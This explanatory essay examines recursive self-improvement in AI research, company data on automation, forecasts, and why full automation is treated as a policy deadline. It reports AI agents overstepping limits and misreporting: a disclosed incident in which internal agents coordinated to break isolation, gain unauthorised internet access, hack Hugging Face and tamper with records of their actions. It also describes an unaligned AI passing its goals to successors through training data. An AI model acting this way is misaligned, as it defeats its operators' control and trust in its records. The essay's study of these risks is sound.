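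Ord compares loops of very different lengths. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking machines might take decades, improving the main training process takes months, and rewriting the software around a model, such as its instructions and tools, can take seconds. But the quickest loops change only a small part of the system. An AI that keeps rewriting its own instructions will probably run out of useful changes unless the underlying model also improves.

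### Very fast growth and unbounded growth

The generation time also decides whether a growth curve can ever become vertical, meaning that capability passes every finite level before some fixed date. The standard model produces such a curve whenever r is above 1, because it treats progress as continuous. Ord instead counts separate rounds of the feedback loop, each of which takes some time and adds some finite improvement. He proves that the curve becomes vertical only if two conditions both hold:

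1. The time needed for infinitely many rounds adds up to a finite total.
2. Capability eventually passes every finite level as the rounds continue.

To meet the first condition, the generation time has to shrink towards zero quickly enough. Suppose round n takes 1/n years, so that the rounds last a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on. The first ten rounds take about 2.9 years and the first million take about 14.4 years. The total grows very slowly but without limit, so there is no date by which infinitely many rounds have happened. If round n instead takes 1/2^n years, the rounds last half a year, a quarter, an eighth and so on, and all of them fit into one year.

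Larger improvements can't make up for rounds of improvement that shorten too slowly. If the nth round takes 1/n years, the capability curve never becomes vertical, even if each round multiplies capability by a huge and growing number. A small, constant gain per round is enough to make the curve vertical if the nth round takes 1/2^n years.

Ord's illustration comes from Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined AI taking over the research that kept doubling the speed of computers. If the first doubling took two years, the AI would then run twice as fast and finish the next in one year, the one after that in six months, and so on. Its speed would become infinite after four years. But factories can't produce a new generation of chips in an hour, so the doubling time would have to stop halving.

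A minimum generation time therefore rules out a vertical curve. In the earlier example, the first doubling of efficiency takes six months and efficiency becomes infinite after about 29 months. Suppose instead that each generation of AI works for three months, at the pace its own efficiency allows, and that all its improvements arrive together in the next model. The last column also assumes that no model is more than twice as efficient as the one before.

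| Months since the start | Efficiency with no minimum generation time | With three-month generations | With three-month generations that at most double efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5 times | 3 times | 3 times |
| 24 | about 190 times | 21 times | 21 times |
| 30 | already infinite | 80 times | 78 times |
| 36 | – | about 500 times | about 300 times |
| 48 | – | over 800,000 times | about 5,000 times |

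The three-month minimum delays the explosion and keeps efficiency from becoming infinite, but growth in the third column still accelerates. By the end of the fourth year, a single new model is 13 times as efficient as its predecessor. For the jumps to keep growing like this, each three months of research would have to produce more progress than the last, which the limits on chips and on sequential work might prevent. Ord finds it quite plausible that each round would instead bring a roughly constant percentage gain. Growth in the last column eventually follows this pattern, with efficiency rising 16-fold a year, up from about threefold in the first year.

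Ord expects progress during an explosion to speed up while AI shortens the generation time, then continue at a fast but steady rate once that time can't fall any further. He expects it to level off as AI approaches some ceiling, which could come from the chips, the type of algorithm or the training data. That ceiling might be far below the limits of intelligence.

A measurement that heads towards infinity can also be misleading. Engineers often measure reliability by how long a system runs between failures. An AI that never fails has an infinite score on this measure, although its success rate has only risen to 100%. Ord thinks the same applies to METR's "time horizon", which measures AI by the length of the tasks it can complete. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task tested, but the AI might still be poor at learning new skills or having original ideas.

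### How long an acceleration could last

These limits lead to very different timetables for governments. Years of progress could be compressed into a few weeks only if nearly all the gains came from changes that don't require a new training run. If each important advance needs a new three-month run, ten successive advances take two and a half years. That is enough time to pass an emergency law in many countries, but hardly enough to negotiate a treaty and build the means of verifying it.

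AI development could still accelerate over months if companies can keep improving existing models or shorten training runs. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that the first AI able to fully automate AI development might create dramatically more advanced systems within months, even with a fixed supply of chips. If experiments must grow with frontier models to stay useful, the pace will depend on new chips and data centres, and the process will take years. Governments would also find this slower process easier to track, because data centres are hard to hide.

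A government watching the first few months couldn't easily tell an explosion from a spurt that is about to stall, because monthly gains of 10%, then 20%, then 30% could be the start of either. Ord concludes that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out a vertical curve without strong assumptions about its shape. Measurements from a single company could be even less informative. According to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, companies that share improvements can form a self-amplifying system even when none of them could sustain the process alone.

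Even if AI progress soon slowed, it could first move faster than governments can respond, since one year at ten times the old pace would bring a decade's worth of new capabilities. But governments would have more time to legislate after a slowdown than if progress kept accelerating, provided nothing irreversible had already happened.

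## How much AI research is automated today, and when the rest might follow

AI already does much of the routine work of AI research at the leading companies. Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on this in 2026, mostly about code and well-specified tasks. Other organisations have tested whether AI agents, which work through long tasks on their own, can do open-ended research, and the agents' results are much less impressive.

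### Anthropic's figures

In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase. The share was in the low single digits before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The typical engineer was also adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. But these figures count lines of code regardless of who decided what the code should do, and a longer program isn't necessarily a better one. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

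Chan and colleagues also cite an Anthropic figure that bears more directly on the threshold. The company reported that Claude completed 26% of its AI research in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March. That percentage overstates progress toward full automation, because people tend to hand over the easiest work first and the supervisors still decide what needs doing.

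Anthropic's most dramatic result comes from a test it repeats with every new model. Claude is given code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The task suits AI unusually well because the goal never changes and every attempt quickly produces a clear score. The same model would not make a frontier training run 52 times faster, because engineers have probably already removed most of the easy waste from that code.

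Two other experiments were closer to actual research. In the first, Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety: whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic measured how much they narrowed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing power. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also did not transfer cleanly to full-size production models, which is a serious weakness because AI research has to produce methods that work on such models.

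The other experiment tested judgement. Anthropic collected 129 moments from research sessions in which a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which was also shown how the session had ended, then compared each model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. Claude Opus 4.5 had the better suggestion 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview, five months later, 64%. Because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, this doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than the staff. The improvement from one model to the next is more informative, although a Claude judge might favour suggestions that resemble its own.

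### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports similar findings from different measurements. By mid-August 2026, agents in the company's research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Before June, the agents' total running time was still less than the staff's working time. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices, and the heaviest-using tenth of researchers more than $7,000.

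Running time and spending measure effort, so eight hours that an agent works on a dead end count as a full working day. The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but OpenAI's supply of computing power had grown too, and the company doesn't separate the effect of the agents from that of the extra computing power. Some of the better evidence is anecdotal. Several teams held office hours to help researchers fix their experiments, and attendance fell so much during 2026 that one team stopped holding them.

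OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge how often agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July on both short and long tasks. But more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed someone to step in at least once.

The company announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is still far from the threshold, because a person has to define the tasks. AI also can't yet do every well-defined task. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

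OpenAI sorted the agents' output using Epoch AI's list of more than sixty AI research tasks, which range from deciding what to work on, through building and running experiments, to communicating the findings. Agents did more of every kind of task in August than in January, with notable growth in technical help and the monitoring of training runs. High-level planning remained a tiny share of their output, partly because OpenAI measured the amount of text, and a plan is much shorter than the program that carries it out. But OpenAI also writes that people still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

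### From faster work to faster progress

The feedback loop depends on how much faster AI itself improves. Companies first tried to estimate this by asking their staff. In March 2026, 130 people from Anthropic's research teams reported a median fourfold productivity gain, though the company expects the true figure to be somewhat lower.

METR has found several reasons to distrust such surveys. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report, criticised the small sample and the framing of the questions in the company's staff survey, and concluded that the results were little evidence about the overall risk. Answers also depend heavily on the wording. In METR's own survey of AI users (May 2026), the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR's staff reported the smallest gains of any group, possibly because they knew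 of earlier research in which people had overestimated how much AI helped them.

A controlled experiment would avoid this problem by comparing how long developers take with and without AI. METR (2026) ran such an experiment again but found the results unreliable. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and those who gain most from AI were probably the most likely to refuse. Some participants ran several agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long they spent on each task.

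That leaves indirect estimates, which vary widely. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that eight times as much code implies that each Anthropic researcher gets more than twice as much done, provided the code is as good and as concise as before. Some of his colleagues disagree. There is even less agreement on how much higher productivity speeds up *AI progress*. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take about a 40-fold productivity gain, roughly ten times the gain it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* rejects this and guesses that about 5-fold would be enough.

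METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the best evidence so far, because it measures how fast Anthropic's models are improving. According to a news summary, Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, staffing and computing power. They tracked Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined test score that Cunningham and colleagues used. Since October 2025 Anthropic's score has risen 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

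*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the current acceleration. METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of it. If that guess is right, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old level, which fits Redwood's view of the relationship better than Anthropic's.

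The estimate is still fragile. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests, and drops to 1.4 if models from other companies are included. It also covers only well-specified tasks, a limit AP (2026) left out when it reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. Outsiders can't check most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it to avoid helping its competitors.

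Those redactions make it harder to assess the limits on chips, data and training time. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks. He also notes that the public models alone could suggest steady progress with a single jump when Mythos arrived. The acceleration becomes clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included, and even then, a year of data is too little to tell a one-time gain from a continuing acceleration.

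### Tests of open-ended research

Outside tests of research ability give a different impression. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions from unpublished work, so the agents couldn't repeat a published answer. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. Two cases are a small sample, and those researchers may have had firm ideas about what a good answer looked like, but experts judge real research in much the same way. AI as Normal Technology's article about the study, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, contrasts it with most tests of automated AI research, which use narrow tasks with easily checked answers.

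In November, Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A high benchmark score therefore does not guarantee that a model can do a research group's ordinary work as well as its staff.

These results are consistent with the company figures. A model can write 80% of a company's code and still be poor at deciding which experiments the company should run. The tests also measure what AI can do largely by itself, whereas at Anthropic and OpenAI skilled people choose the tasks, notice mistakes and redirect the agents. AI can therefore greatly speed up a company well before it could replace the researchers.

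### Why code and judgement can diverge

Companies can train a model on millions of computer-checked coding attempts, but research decisions rarely give quick, clear feedback. If a team spends a month on a new way of filtering data and it fails, nobody learns what the team would have found by working on something else. If it succeeds on a small model, the team may not find out until much later whether it also works on a large one. Companies have far fewer research decisions than coding attempts to train a model on, and it is harder to tell which decisions were good.

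Code can also grow much faster than useful research. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that greatly reduced one type of error in Anthropic's software. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years, so without Claude nobody would have done it. The fixes were useful, but they added more to the company's code than to its knowledge of how to build better AI.

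Suppose a team used to write code for ten experiments a week and, with agents, can now write code for eighty. If it has enough chips for only twenty, it will run twice as many experiments as before, even though it writes eight times as much code. It also has to pick the best twenty out of eighty, which makes judgement more important.

Anthropic replies that brilliant judgement may matter less than people think. Major ideas such as the transformer come years apart, and most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. Claude is good at this work. Even if it never develops good research taste, a researcher who only has to set directions can oversee much more work than before. Anthropic adds that AI may eventually acquire taste too, just as it learned to explain jokes.

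The first part of this reply is a convincing argument for faster progress, but it doesn't show that AI will reach the threshold, which requires it to make the remaining decisions too. Jack Clark of Anthropic accepts part of the objection. In a reply to a reader of his newsletter, Import AI, he writes that he is very confident of further huge improvements in engineering, but that there is little evidence of insights that change a whole field.

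### What AI researchers expect

AI researchers disagree about this too. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven were current or former researchers at frontier AI companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes and covered how AI might automate AI research, how companies would use such systems, and what the risks were.

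Most of the 25 expected AI to progress from tool to collaborator to autonomous researcher. Seventeen described AI becoming very good first at programming and then at research. One researcher at a frontier company thought a model that is really good at coding is "almost already very good at ML R&D" (machine learning research). The later study by Kirgis and colleagues is evidence against this view, at least for the agents it tested.

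Beyond that point, the participants disagreed about when AI would reach full automation and how fast progress would be afterwards. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the frontier companies. Company researchers can see unreleased models and internal data, so they may know more. But people who expect rapid progress are also more likely to join these companies, and their employers benefit if others share that expectation. The study can't separate these explanations.

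Twenty of the 25 participants considered automating AI research to be among the most severe and urgent AI risks. Of the 20 who gave a clear view on what companies would do with models capable of AI research, half expected companies to keep them for internal use and a fifth expected a public release. The most common reason for expecting secrecy was that a public release would also help competitors. Participants were divided over regulatory "red lines", but almost all favoured more transparency.

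These numbers don't represent AI researchers in general. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and only about one in seven took part. They found seven of the participants through papers on topics such as recursive self-improvement, eight through relevant workshops, and ten through recommendations and professional contacts. People who consider recursive self-improvement far-fetched were probably less likely to be invited or to accept. The interviews are also more than a year old. Four participants described progress from systems that could handle one- to two-hour software tasks to systems that could handle 40-hour research projects. About six months later, according to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 was managing 12-hour software tasks.

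### Forecasts of the date

Forecasters most often estimate when AI will reach the threshold by extending the trend in METR's time horizon. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. Chan and colleagues note that this horizon doubled roughly every seven months at first and has doubled about every three months since 2024. If the faster trend continued, by mid-2028 AI could complete projects that take an expert several months.

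The result is very sensitive to the doubling time. Anthropic puts it at four months, and in one of the trends plotted in *METR Time Horizons* it returns to seven months by the end of 2026. The three rates give very different task lengths when projected from the 12-hour tasks of Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, assuming 40-hour weeks.

| Doubling time | Length of task that AI could complete by July 2028 |
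|---|---|
| 3 months | Nearly four years of work |
| 4 months | About nine months of work |
| 7 months | About five weeks of work |

Even AI that can do nine-month tasks might not fully automate AI research. METR's tasks are mostly about software, which AI companies focus on in training, and a system that fails half the time still needs someone to catch its failures. The starting point is also becoming less certain. Mythos Preview was already near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are becoming harder to measure.

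A more direct method is to extend the share of research that AI already does. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and concluded that Claude could be leading the company's research by mid-2027, and that the research could plausibly be close to fully automated by the end of that year. A simple check gives a similar date. The rise from 1% to 26% in five months averages five percentage points a month, and a straight line at that rate reaches 100% in November 2027. An S-shaped curve through the same two points would reach 99% as early as April 2027. But outside tests suggest that the last part of the work may be much harder than the first quarter of it, and neither curve allows for that.

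Other forecasts rely more on judgement. One is Clark's estimate of a more than 60% chance that a model will fully train its own successor by the end of 2028. Much of the supporting evidence in *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) is about engineering, including near-perfect scores on a standard programming test and his observation that most people he meets at frontier companies now code entirely through AI. OpenAI's date of March 2028 is a target, and the company says its planned AI researcher will work under human supervision. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Mowshowitz thinks the twofold speed-up at Anthropic is several months ahead of that scenario.

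Other forecasts are slower. The newsletter Natural 20 reports that a METR forecasting model from around the release of Claude Opus 4.6 had a median date of 2032 for automating 99% of AI research tasks. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* cites a 2023 survey of almost 3,000 AI researchers, who gave a 50% chance that AI could do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2047. That is much harder than automating AI research because it includes physical work, and the researchers answered before coding agents existed.

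| Forecast | Event | Date | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Todd, November 2026 | Near-full automation of research at Anthropic | End of 2027 | Extending Anthropic's internal data |
| Chan and colleagues, 2026 | AI completes research projects lasting several months | Mid-2028 | Extending METR's time horizon |
| Clark, 2026 | A model fully trains its successor | More than 60% likely by the end of 2028 | Judgement |
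| METR model, early 2026 | AI does 99% of AI research tasks | Median of 2032 | Forecasting model |
| Survey of AI researchers, 2023 | AI does every job better and more cheaply | 50% likely by 2047 | Survey |

The forecasts differ partly because they predict different events, but those about AI research alone still span about five years. A median of 2032 means an even chance of a later date.

Recent forecasting errors have mostly been underestimates. In August 2025, METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* suggested that AI might match people at months-long research projects "in under a decade" if trends held. A year later, Chan and colleagues' extrapolation put such projects less than two years away. Mowshowitz notes that METR's own team hadn't expected to find a substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only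 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. However, these forecasts concerned well-specified work. There is no comparable record of forecasts for open-ended research, which AI still has to master before it reaches the threshold.

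## Why full automation of AI research is treated as a deadline for policy

Uncertainty about the date would matter less if governments could wait until the threshold was reached and then respond. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that full recursive self-improvement "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". Scientific American reported that the company wants the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, so that society and alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend) can keep up.

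People treat the threshold as a deadline for four main reasons: laws would take too long to pass, whoever was ahead could become too powerful for others to hold to an agreement, people would lose the ability to correct the research, and society would stop learning from small failures. Some of these problems depend on the threshold much more than others.

### Laws would take too long

Suppose a legislature needs 18 months to pass a law on advanced AI and bring it into force. If AI is progressing at ten times its old pace, those 18 months bring as much progress as 15 years used to. For comparison, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes the best language models of 2019, seven years ago, as barely coherent.

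The same sum for other political processes, with lengths chosen for illustration, looks like this:

| Process | Time it takes | Years of old-pace progress, if AI moves twice as fast | Years of old-pace progress, if AI moves ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency law | 6 weeks | About a quarter | Just over 1 |
| Ordinary law | 18 months | 3 | 15 |
| Treaty | 5 years | 10 | 50 |

The twofold column is close to METR's estimate for Anthropic today. Progress might not reach the pace in the tenfold column as soon as AI crosses the threshold. Chan and colleagues estimate that this would take about 17 months, during which AI efficiency would improve as much as it does in nearly three and a half years today. If a government began drafting a law at the threshold, the law would be about three and a half years out of date when it was finished. That is bad, but lawmakers have coped with similar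 delays before. If the government began 17 months later, the law would be 15 years out of date.

MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that human thought and political timetables wouldn't speed up along with the technology. If they did, the same events would just happen sooner. The two writers illustrate the mismatch by compressing the last century's events into ten years. The Cuban missile crisis then lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that a decision within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

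Ord has a similar worry about AI companies. He expects RSI to speed up the development of new capabilities more than it speeds up safety research, the companies' own deliberations or society's efforts to understand what is happening.

But faster progress inside AI companies doesn't make everything outside them change faster. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that how fast people and organisations can change limits AI's effects on society more than how fast its capabilities progress. Two of them had argued this at length in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a Knight First Amendment Institute essay, where they wrote that the use of AI in safety-critical fields lags decades behind its invention. A hospital can't absorb 15 years' worth of new AI in 18 months, since it has to test the systems, train its staff and settle who is liable for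 mistakes. Legislators who want to regulate AI in hospitals have much more time than the table suggests.

This is a good objection for uses of AI that need large organisations to cooperate, but it is weaker for harms that don't. Chan and colleagues compare viruses with vaccines. AI could speed up the design of both, but a virus spreads by itself, while a vaccine has to be manufactured, distributed and injected into each person. Slow institutions therefore delay the defence more than the attack. Computer security is more balanced because AI can find and repair weaknesses as well as exploit them, although organisations still have to install the repairs.

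Kapoor and colleagues expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they want resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, to become central to managing AI risks. They accept that slowing change can give society valuable time, though they object to preserving the status quo for its own sake. But resilience takes years to build too. If Kapoor and colleagues are right, governments have more time to regulate everyday uses of AI, but they still need to start early on defences against the faster harms.

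AI might also speed up government. Chan and colleagues cite a study in which AI helped people find common ground in democratic deliberation, and AI could also help with drafting and analysis. But suppose such work takes up 12 of the 18 months and AI cuts that time to zero. At the tenfold pace, there would still be five years' worth of progress during the remaining six months of hearings, bargaining and votes. Officials would also need permission to use the AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse noted in 2025 that British and American civil servants in sensitive areas couldn't easily use the best models available to the public.

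### A leader too strong to hold to an agreement

Rivals keep agreements partly because each can punish the other for breaking them. According to Chan and colleagues, the checks between states, companies and branches of government work only while none of them can "vastly out-think and out-execute the others".

Ord expects RSI to widen the gap between the leading AI system and a rival a few months behind. If progress became ten times faster, a country's three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at the old pace. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one in this way, for instance in cyberspace. Rivals who saw this coming might threaten or attack first, so the danger could begin before anybody was far ahead.

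MacAskill and Moorhouse add that a fair bargain is easiest to strike while nobody knows who will win. Suppose the United States and China each think that they have an even chance of reaching superintelligence first, and that the winner could take everything. They could agree that the winner keeps 80% of the power and resources and the loser gets 20%. Each side's expected share is half with or without the agreement, but the agreement removes the risk of ending up with nothing. Once one side has won, it has no selfish reason to offer the loser 20%.

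That is a strong argument for negotiating early, but a treaty must also leave the weaker parties with some leverage over the stronger one after the threshold. The winner would also have no selfish reason to keep an old promise unless the loser could still enforce it. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that making such promises credible would be very hard. Their proposal to spread data centres and essential parts of the chip supply chain across several democratic countries might help, because each of those countries would then have something to withhold from a partner that broke its word.

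The threshold matters most for the bargaining power of the companies' own researchers. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that machine learning researchers could form a union and refuse to work for companies or governments that cross certain red lines. They would lose most of this influence once AI could do their jobs. The employees who signed the July 2026 letter on pacing AI research still have this influence.

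The leader might not stay far ahead, though. Chan and colleagues mention that the spread of capabilities to others could preserve checks on power, and they cite an estimate that open models, which anyone can download, are about four months behind the best closed ones. If the delay stayed at four months while progress ran at ten times the old pace, the gap would grow to more than three years of progress at the old pace. But the followers would also speed up four months later, and they would catch up if the leader's progress levelled off. Meanwhile, states that were behind would still have their armies, and some would still control equipment that chipmakers need. The leader would have to make its advantage permanent before the others caught up, and nobody knows whether a few months would be enough.

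### People would lose the means to correct the research

Human researchers read code, notice odd results and stop experiments that have gone wrong. Chan and colleagues argue that as people become less involved in AI research, they could lose both the opportunity and the expertise to find and fix problems. People lose the opportunity when they stop looking at the work, and they lose the expertise more slowly, as they fall behind in understanding the newest systems. A government that later wanted to put people back in charge would have trouble finding anyone qualified.

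Mistakes could also pass from one generation of AI to the next. Ord warns that RSI could let a single unaligned AI, one whose goals differ from what its makers intended, corrupt all its successors. For example, a model that selects its successor's training data could choose examples that instil its own goals, and the successor would then select the data for the next model. A person checking the first selection might catch the problem, but ten generations later the AI tools people use for checking might have the same fault.

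An incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 shows that AI agents can already evade their operators. According to Chan and colleagues, about 1,200 of OpenAI's internal agents were supposed to complete cybersecurity tests in isolation, but they coordinated through a makeshift message board and gained internet access without authorisation. They then hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to obtain private information, and tried to tamper with the records of their own actions.

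This supports the worry about oversight, but it doesn't show that full automation is the critical point. People were still running OpenAI's research when it happened. They were also able to investigate it afterwards, and researchers from METR and Redwood Research published their own study of the agents' behaviour. It is unclear whether people could still investigate such an event after years of leaving the research to AI.

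A company whose AI could do all the research might still choose to have people review each step, but this would put it at a competitive disadvantage. If AI needs one day to develop an improvement and people need 30 days to review it, a rival that skips the review can move about 30 times as fast. Companies would probably keep such reviews only if they all had to. A law requiring them would be easier to pass now, while human review slows companies down relatively little.

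AI could take over some of the checking and might also speed up safety research. Chan and colleagues accept this possibility, but write that reliable oversight by AI remains an unsolved problem and that recent systems have become harder to oversee. If AI solves that problem before companies withdraw their people, most of this argument for a deadline no longer applies, but nobody can count on that yet.

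### Fewer mild failures to learn from

Societies often make a technology safer after it has gone wrong on a small scale. AI companies do the same when users find a fault in one model and the company corrects it in the next. Ord argues that recursive self-improvement could take away this opportunity by making the jump from one release to the next much larger.

Suppose a company releases a new model every six months. If progress becomes ten times faster, each model will be five years of progress, at the old rate, ahead of the last. A weak model that ignores an instruction might delete somebody's files, but with gaps that large between releases, the first model to show the same fault in a serious form might be running a power grid.

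The company could keep the jumps as small as before by releasing a model every 18 days. But people need time to notice that something has gone wrong, find the cause, and get companies or lawmakers to act on it. If this takes a year at the tenfold pace, the findings will concern a system that is out of date by what used to be a decade of progress. Companies might also release nothing and use their best models only for research, as some researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues expected. Outsiders would then see no intermediate models.

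Uneven progress could provide some of the missing warnings. Chan and colleagues think AI might become superhuman in narrow fields such as cybersecurity and mathematics long before it is superhuman in general, which would give society more time to respond. The Hugging Face incident looks like such a warning, since it was serious enough to attract attention but nobody has called it a catastrophe. Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked results and on open-ended ones. If that gap persists, governments may have years of experience with systems that are dangerous in a few fields before they face one that is dangerous in most.

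That experience might not transfer from one field to another. A government could become very good at containing AI hackers and still be unable to produce vaccines quickly. Chan and colleagues mention that AI models could become capable of helping with biological weapons before there are adequate safeguards against misuse. Failures in cybersecurity would give little warning of that.

### A line through a gradual process

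Automation of AI research will happen gradually. Claude already does part of Anthropic's research, and its share is growing. There is no obvious qualitative difference between 98% and 99% automation, so any exact threshold is partly a convention.

The gradual change also separates two things that people often treat as one deadline. One is the date when AI progress becomes too fast for ordinary politics. The other is the date when companies no longer need human researchers. These could be years apart in either order:

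- *Fast progress with people still involved.* Suppose AI does nearly all the research and progress becomes ten times as fast, but people still make a few important decisions. Laws are already too slow, a small lead is already worth years, and releases already come in large jumps. AI hasn't reached the threshold.
- *Full automation without fast progress.* Suppose AI can do all the research, but a shortage of chips keeps progress close to its present pace. Lawmakers have as much time as they do now. But the researchers have lost their bargaining power, and people may be losing the expertise to correct mistakes.

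Full automation is therefore a good marker for the loss of oversight and of the researchers' influence. It is only a rough guide to the problems caused by speed, so a government worried about those should pay more attention to the pace of progress.

Diminishing returns, a shortage of chips or tasks that are hard to automate could prevent the fast progress. Companies can also profit from the idea of an intelligence explosion, which Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calls one of the promises of the AI boom. Salvaggio also notes that Anthropic commissioned METR's report on the company's acceleration and was preparing to sell shares to the public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. These are reasons to examine Anthropic's evidence closely, but they don't show that it is wrong.

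Acting on a false alarm would also do harm. Chan and colleagues expect faster AI progress to bring medical cures and other benefits forward by years or decades, so unnecessary restrictions would delay them. They also warn that a government could abuse badly designed powers by slowing down every company except its favourite. The possibility that no explosion happens is therefore a good argument against drastic, irreversible measures. It is a much weaker argument against requiring companies to report how much of their research AI does, since reporting would take little effort and would help show whether an explosion is coming.

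### Much harder, but not impossible

The four arguments don't support the idea, implied by some talk of a deadline, that no policy is possible after the threshold. Chan and colleagues urge governments to prepare early, but they also recommend emergency plans for a loss of control and arrangements with data centre operators for pausing particular AI research. Those measures would be pointless if governments could do nothing once an explosion had begun.

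Even after AI research is fully automated, governments would lose all influence only if a company or foreign power became strong enough to ignore them, or if AI systems spread to computers that nobody could find and shut down. Chan and colleagues take both dangers seriously, but neither necessarily follows from AI doing AI research. Until one of them happens, a government can still send officials to a data centre and have it switched off.

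The arguments do support the narrower claim that policies become much harder if they need long deliberation or leverage over the leader. A detailed licensing system needs deliberation, because officials have to consult experts, write rules and revise them when they fail. A treaty needs both deliberation and leverage. Election timetables add to the delay. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that political terms normally last years, so voters who want different people in charge during an intelligence explosion may have to choose them before it starts.

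MacAskill and Moorhouse partly accept the view that people should leave every problem except alignment to future AI, which would solve it better than we can. If AI will soon transform drug discovery, for example, they see limited value in spending more now on searching for drugs by hand, or in preparing now for advanced nanotechnology, which they expect to come late. They reject the view for problems that arrive before AI can help with them, and for those whose solutions depend on a balance of power that might not last. If a small group had already used AI to seize control of a country, a wiser AI built later would be of little use, because the same group would control it.

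### Why a line is useful in politics

A threshold can be useful even if its exact position is a convention. People grow up gradually too, but the law has to set a voting age. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare gradual AI progress to the frog in slowly heating water. If each step is modest, there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something serious is happening. They suggest agreeing in advance on a trigger point that marks the start of an intelligence explosion, such as the automation of 50% of machine learning researchers' labour.

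An agreed trigger would turn a gradual process into an event. A legislature could attach duties to it, campaigners could ask candidates what they would do when it came, and officials could rehearse their response. In *Idea: the intelligence explosion convention*, MacAskill (2026) proposes that such a point should be followed by a one-month American pause and an international convention. A trigger could also make compromise easier between people who disagree about the future. Someone who thinks AI will never automate half of AI research gives up little by accepting strict rules that apply only if it does.

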